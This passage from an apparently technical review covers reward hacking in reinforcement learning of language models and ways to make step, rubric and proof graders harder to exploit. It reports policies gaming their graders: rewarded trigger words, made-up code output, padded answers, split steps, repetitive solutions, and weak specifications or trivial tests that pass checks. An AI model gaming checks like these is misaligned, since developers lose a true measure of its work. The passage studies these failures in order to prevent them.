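| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The three most harmful errors are both optimistic and systematic. Neither property alone was enough to do severe damage here. Accepting wrong answers at random is optimistic, but the policy can't learn to cause a random error. The formatting error is systematic but pessimistic, and the policy learned to avoid the mark that triggered it.

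The two trigger words had different effects because of what the policies wrote alongside them. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" added it to mostly correct working. Soon every response earned full reward, and learning stalled. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up its output.

A trigger also has to be common enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues tried several three-word phrases, including "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of responses before training, and "let me verify", which appeared in 5.9%. Both occurred mainly in worse-than-average responses. Rewarding the first reduced the true reward to 0.02, while rewarding the second left it at 0.89, about as good as training with a perfect check.

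This limits what testing a grader before training can show. Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as the predictor that Egashira and colleagues lacked, but the explanations Arunkumar and colleagues prepared included padded ones, so their test already contained the exploit the policy later learned. A grader that accepts any text containing "python" would pass a test in which no text contains the word.

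Some real grader errors are harmless because policies don't exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some incorrect programs. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, these tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave language-model judges eight deliberate biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps.

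Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Rubric rewards resemble step rewards because they divide a response into many small judgments. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a judge marked a list of criteria as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's work but was not used in training.

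Before training, the weaker of two judges wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. That figure greatly understates how much training exploited the judge's errors. Early in training, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

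Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves are a cause. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The evidence is correlational, but the incentive resembles that of the recall-only grader, which credits every relevant feature and doesn't penalize padding. A more accurate judge would apply such a rubric more faithfully, so it still wouldn't penalize padding.

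## Combining step rewards with answer checks and formal proof

Several recent methods keep step scores but combine them with a check that is harder to exploit than a trained grader, such as an answer key or a proof checker. The simplest is gating, which counts a solution's step score only if its final answer is right.

Suppose a policy writes four solutions to a problem, and a grader gives each solution's steps a score between 0 and 1. The grader overrates polished writing. Two of the solutions are flawed, and both are polished. The table compares adding the step score to the answer check with gating the step score on the answer check.

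| Solution | Answer check | Step score | Added | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound steps | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Right answer, flawed steps | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong answer, mostly sound steps | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, flawed steps | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Gating removes the reward that wrong solutions earn with persuasive steps. It doesn't change the first two rows, where the flawed solution still earns more than the sound one. In a group of only those two, normalization would turn 1.8 and 1.9 into −1 and +1, the same values a wrong and a right answer would get. So as a policy learns to solve more of its training problems, the grader's errors have more influence on what it learns next. In a group of only the last two solutions, both gated rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

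One objection is that a gate brings back what Ought wanted to avoid, a measured result that the policy can game. Training also credits early steps for opening the gate, which removes MONA's protection against multi-step exploits, just as approval that depends on outcomes does. The strength of this objection depends on the check, and it is much stronger for agents than for mathematics. A policy can't change the answer key to a math problem, so it can game the check only by guessing or recalling the answer. But an agent that writes the tests for its own program can open the gate with trivial tests.

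### When every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses the opposite gate. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, only the answer check counts. If all the answers are wrong, the answer check gives no signal, so the PRM is used instead. When each solution has a 5% chance of being right, about 66% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers (0.95⁸). The paper's smaller policy (1.5 billion parameters) got only wrong answers on 45.6% of the MATH training problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through them.

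The table shows this policy's accuracy after training, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check | 24.8% |
| Answer check, with a corrected algorithm (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate clearly matters, since adding it to the product of step scores raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. Using a PRM at all helps much less. The paper reports improvements of about 20% and 12% for its two policies, but these are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains over the plain answer check are 3.0 and 1.6, and the smaller policy's lead over Dr. GRPO is only 1.2. Most of the 12% comes from the AIME, where the larger policy solved one more problem out of 30, raising its accuracy from 6.67% to 10%.

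Under this gate, the grader's errors affect training only on problems the policy can't solve, where persuasive but invalid steps are the greatest risk. The paper proves that a trick has no effect on training if it raises or rescales the scores of all solutions in a group equally. Training can still reward a trick that only some of the solutions use. It can also reward length, because each step is credited with the scores of all later steps.

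To test whether the policy had learned to please one particular grader, the researchers scored its solutions with a second PRM.

| Policy trained on | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from the second PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first policy's high scores came mostly from quirks of its own grader. VeriGate's policy scored higher with the second grader, but it didn't give correct answers any more often.

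### Ranking wrong answers without rewarding them

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores on every problem. It subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in a group from each wrong solution's score. In the example with four solutions, 0.7 and 0.9 become −0.1 and +0.1, so wrong solutions earn no bonus on average. Right solutions keep their full scores of 0.8 and 0.9. The grader still ranks the flawed solution above the sound one in both pairs.

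The paper describes the subtraction as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. That can't be right, because a bonus for every wrong solution pushes the policy towards wrong answers, and the method is meant to remove that push, which changes the average update.

A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way solved 74.9% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 68.4% for one trained on answer checks alone. Without the subtraction it solved 67.8%, so step scores helped on this benchmark only when the subtraction removed the bonus for wrong answers. The advantage is less clear for a 7-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 42.1% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for the better of two policies trained on answer checks.

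### Rewarding the part before the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the PRM only to locate the first error in a wrong solution. Of the 3,000 wrong solutions they examined, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. Their method, VPPO, credits every token of a correct solution with 1. In a wrong solution, it credits the tokens before the first error with 0.5 and the rest with 0, then subtracts the group's average.

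The first step that the PRM scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. Raising a step's score from 0.85 to 0.99 therefore gains nothing, which removes much of the incentive to optimize for the PRM's score.

The policy learned a different exploit, splitting its steps. If one long step contains two correct calculations followed by an error, the whole step counts as wrong. If the policy writes the same mathematics as three steps, it earns credit for the first two. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding credit from the last stretch before the error, using the length of the question as the cutoff. This greatly reduced the number of steps, but they acknowledge that the method still depends on how the policy divides its work.

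The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The "blend" is a weighted average of the answer check and the mean step score.

| Policy | Answer check | Blend | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base version | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, base version | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The blend did worse than the answer check alone for all three policies, so simply including an answer check doesn't make step scores useful.

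VPPO and *VeriGate* both ignore the grader's scores when a solution's answer is right. This protects right answers from the grader's errors, but it also gives a lucky solution like solution B full credit for its false steps. Catching such solutions was one of the main reasons for using step rewards. A developer can let the grader score solutions with right answers and accept some pressure towards its errors, or ignore its scores and leave bad reasoning in those solutions uncorrected.

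### Predicting the answer from the steps

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) use the grader's training to connect step scores to the answer. For each step, the grader estimates h, the probability that the solution goes wrong there if it was on track until then. Multiplying the values of 1 − h across all steps gives the predicted chance of a right answer, and each step's reward is log(1 − h).

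If h is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for three steps, the predicted chance is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. The rewards are the natural logs of those three factors, about −0.05, −0.11 and −0.22. No step's reward can exceed zero, so adding extra steps can't raise the total.

The paper derives these rewards from potential-based shaping, which guarantees that adding them to an original reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without an answer check, there is no original reward, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the grader's predicted chance of success, so training maximizes that prediction, which can be wrong. The grader learned to predict success from the *Math-Shepherd* rollout labels.

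The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with several rewards. One was PRIME, a 2025 method from Cui and colleagues that updates the grader along with the policy and needs an answer check to do so. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Method | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | not tested |
| Minimum rule of Cheng and colleagues | 42.2% | 46.7% |
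| PRIME | not possible | 44.5% |
| Conditional rewards | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM, the policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With conditional rewards, training stayed stable even without answer checks, which is another counterexample to the claim that training on a PRM alone must fail. Some individual results are noisy. On the 2024 AIME, adding answer checks lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

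### Retraining the grader

A fixed grader's weaknesses remain throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit them. Retraining the grader on the policy's latest solutions, as PRIME does, can fix a weakness after the policy starts exploiting it. If a stock phrase begins to earn high scores in solutions with wrong answers, the next round of training teaches the grader to score it lower. But the labels come from the answer check, so retraining won't correct a scoring error that usually occurs in solutions with right answers. In the comparison above, PRIME also did worse than two methods with fixed graders, although the researchers who ran the comparison were testing their own method against PRIME.

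DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, but gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it did so because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, the correctness of intermediate steps is hard to judge, and a trained PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a retraining pipeline. In the first stage of the work, DeepSeek instead used rules to check the accuracy and format of R1-Zero's responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes reward hacking with a trained reward model for helpfulness, along with worse performance on complex reasoning.

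Ten months later, the company published a system that relies on a trained grader of reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write proofs, which often have no final answer to check. They graded each proof as a whole, which avoided the problem of defining steps. A model called the verifier lists a proof's flaws and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

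The researchers first trained the verifier to match scores from mathematical experts. It could still earn reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the criticisms were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

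The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores remained as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise could be due to reward hacking.

The policy had to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward weighted the verifier's score for the proof at 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment at 0.24. The table shows the rewards when the meta-verifier finds no fault with the assessment's criticisms.

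| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy always gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for denying it, provided the verifier has detected the flaw. If the verifier misses it, the policy gets the full 1.00 for claiming that the proof is perfect. The policy starts each round of training as a copy of the verifier, so the two are likely to miss the same flaws.

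As the policy improved, its new proofs became training data for the verifier. In the last two rounds, people labelled none of these proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof received a 1. Repeated analysis catches flaws that the verifier misses only occasionally, but a proof whose flaws it misses every time receives a 1, which trains the next verifier to accept those flaws.

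Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figure. In the final test, human experts marked the policy's proofs, which provides the best evidence that it wasn't merely exploiting its graders' errors. The policy scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. To get these results, the system refined a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds and checked each proof 64 times.

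DeepSeek's two positions are compatible. The later system needs the retraining pipeline that the company had earlier counted as a drawback. It also grades whole proofs, so it isn't evidence that rewarding individual steps would have worked. But it does show that a trained grader of reasoning can support strong training if developers keep updating it and have people check the results.

### Correcting the grader from inside

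Developers can also try to remove a grader's bias without retraining it. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a PRM that scored a step 0.973 even though the step required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They attribute this to features of the text unrelated to correctness, such as style, step length and common phrases.

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the PRM's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled steps that were wrong but scored highly, and looked for the features whose activity differed most between these steps and all others. They then computed each step's score with those features set to a range of values, and averaged the results, weighting each by how common its value was.

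For example, suppose a step would score 0.9 with a "confident tone" feature switched on and 0.3 with it off, and half of all steps have the feature. The corrected score is 0.6 either way, so adding a confident tone no longer raises the score.

When the corrected scores were used to guide a search for solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems. The scores of the wrong steps that the PRM had overrated fell by only about 0.04 on average, so a step that scored 0.973 would typically still score above 0.9.

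Song and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected grader. The correction covers only features that had already misled the PRM, and reinforcement learning would put pressure on whatever features remained. A developer could repeat the procedure as new exploits appeared, but each round would need new labels for the wrong steps.

### Exact labels and exact rules

A program can sometimes check whether a step is valid. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two such programs, Z3 and Isabelle, to label 40,000 steps in formal logic and mathematics.

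In one of their examples, the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A". The first step concludes B from A and "A implies B". The second concludes C from B and "A implies B", when it should have cited "B implies C". The program labels a step "incorrect" if its cited premises could be true while its conclusion is false, so it rejects the second step even though C follows from the full set of premises. A rollout label would probably have missed this error, because the answer is right.

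A PRM trained on these labels also got better at judging ordinary written mathematics. It scored correct steps above incorrect ones in 85.8% of comparisons, up from 75.9% before training. In best-of-7 selection on four math benchmarks, average accuracy rose only from 64.8% to 66.2%. The labels are exact, but the PRM trained on them still makes errors that a policy could exploit.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) keeps the exact check. CoreThink AI's system leaves the main model unchanged and learns a program made of small modules. Each module's output must satisfy a contract. For example, a call to a software tool must name an existing tool and supply inputs of the right types.

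Bhat distinguishes contracts that a program can check exhaustively from those that only catch certain violations. One module expands terms using a fixed dictionary. Its contract guarantees that every inserted phrase comes from the dictionary and that nothing else changes. A trained model still decides which terms to expand, and the contract doesn't check whether those choices are good. Any pressure to score highly would therefore fall on those choices.

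A rule can also be exact and still be wrong. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains agents to follow rules in settings such as banking and travel, warns that a checkable reward is exact with respect to its conditions, "not to the author's intent". In training, 71 attempts completed their task but broke a rule, and in 26 of those the rule had blocked a legitimate action. The paper recommends first running an untrained model's attempts through the rules to see whether the rules block anything a task requires.

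### Proof assistants

Isabelle and Lean are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean rejects 60 − 12 = 54 however confident the policy's wording is, and trying twenty variants of an invalid step gives the policy no better chance of getting one accepted than trying a single variant.

Systems that write proofs in these languages can solve hard competition problems. Shao and colleagues report that AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it needed intensive computation, and that Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 competition.

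In Lean, the difference between step rewards and outcome rewards largely disappears. Lean accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid, so a reward for completing the proof can't go to a lucky solution like solution B. Padding the proof with trivial valid steps earns nothing extra.

The drawback is that an unfinished proof gets no reward, however promising it is. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes *Goedel-Code-Prover* as splitting a theorem about a program into smaller ones and scoring the possible splits with a measure of progress. That measure is another proxy. If it is poor, the system wastes effort on bad splits, but Lean still won't accept a false theorem.

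Lean checks only the statement it receives. If someone translating the library problem into Lean writes that the school gets 18 books instead of 12, Lean will certify that each shelf holds 7. For a famous conjecture, mathematicians can compare a short formal statement with the original and leave the long proof to the checker. Stating what software should do is harder. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* warns that models can exploit a verifier by writing weak or empty specifications. If the policy writes the specification as well as the proof, the pressure moves to the specification, so someone else has to write or check it.

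Most requests have no formal version. Bhat excludes summarizing and open-ended writing from typed contracts because their quality is a matter of judgment. A program could check the dose calculation in a medical answer, but not whether the patients in a drug trial were similar enough to the person asking.
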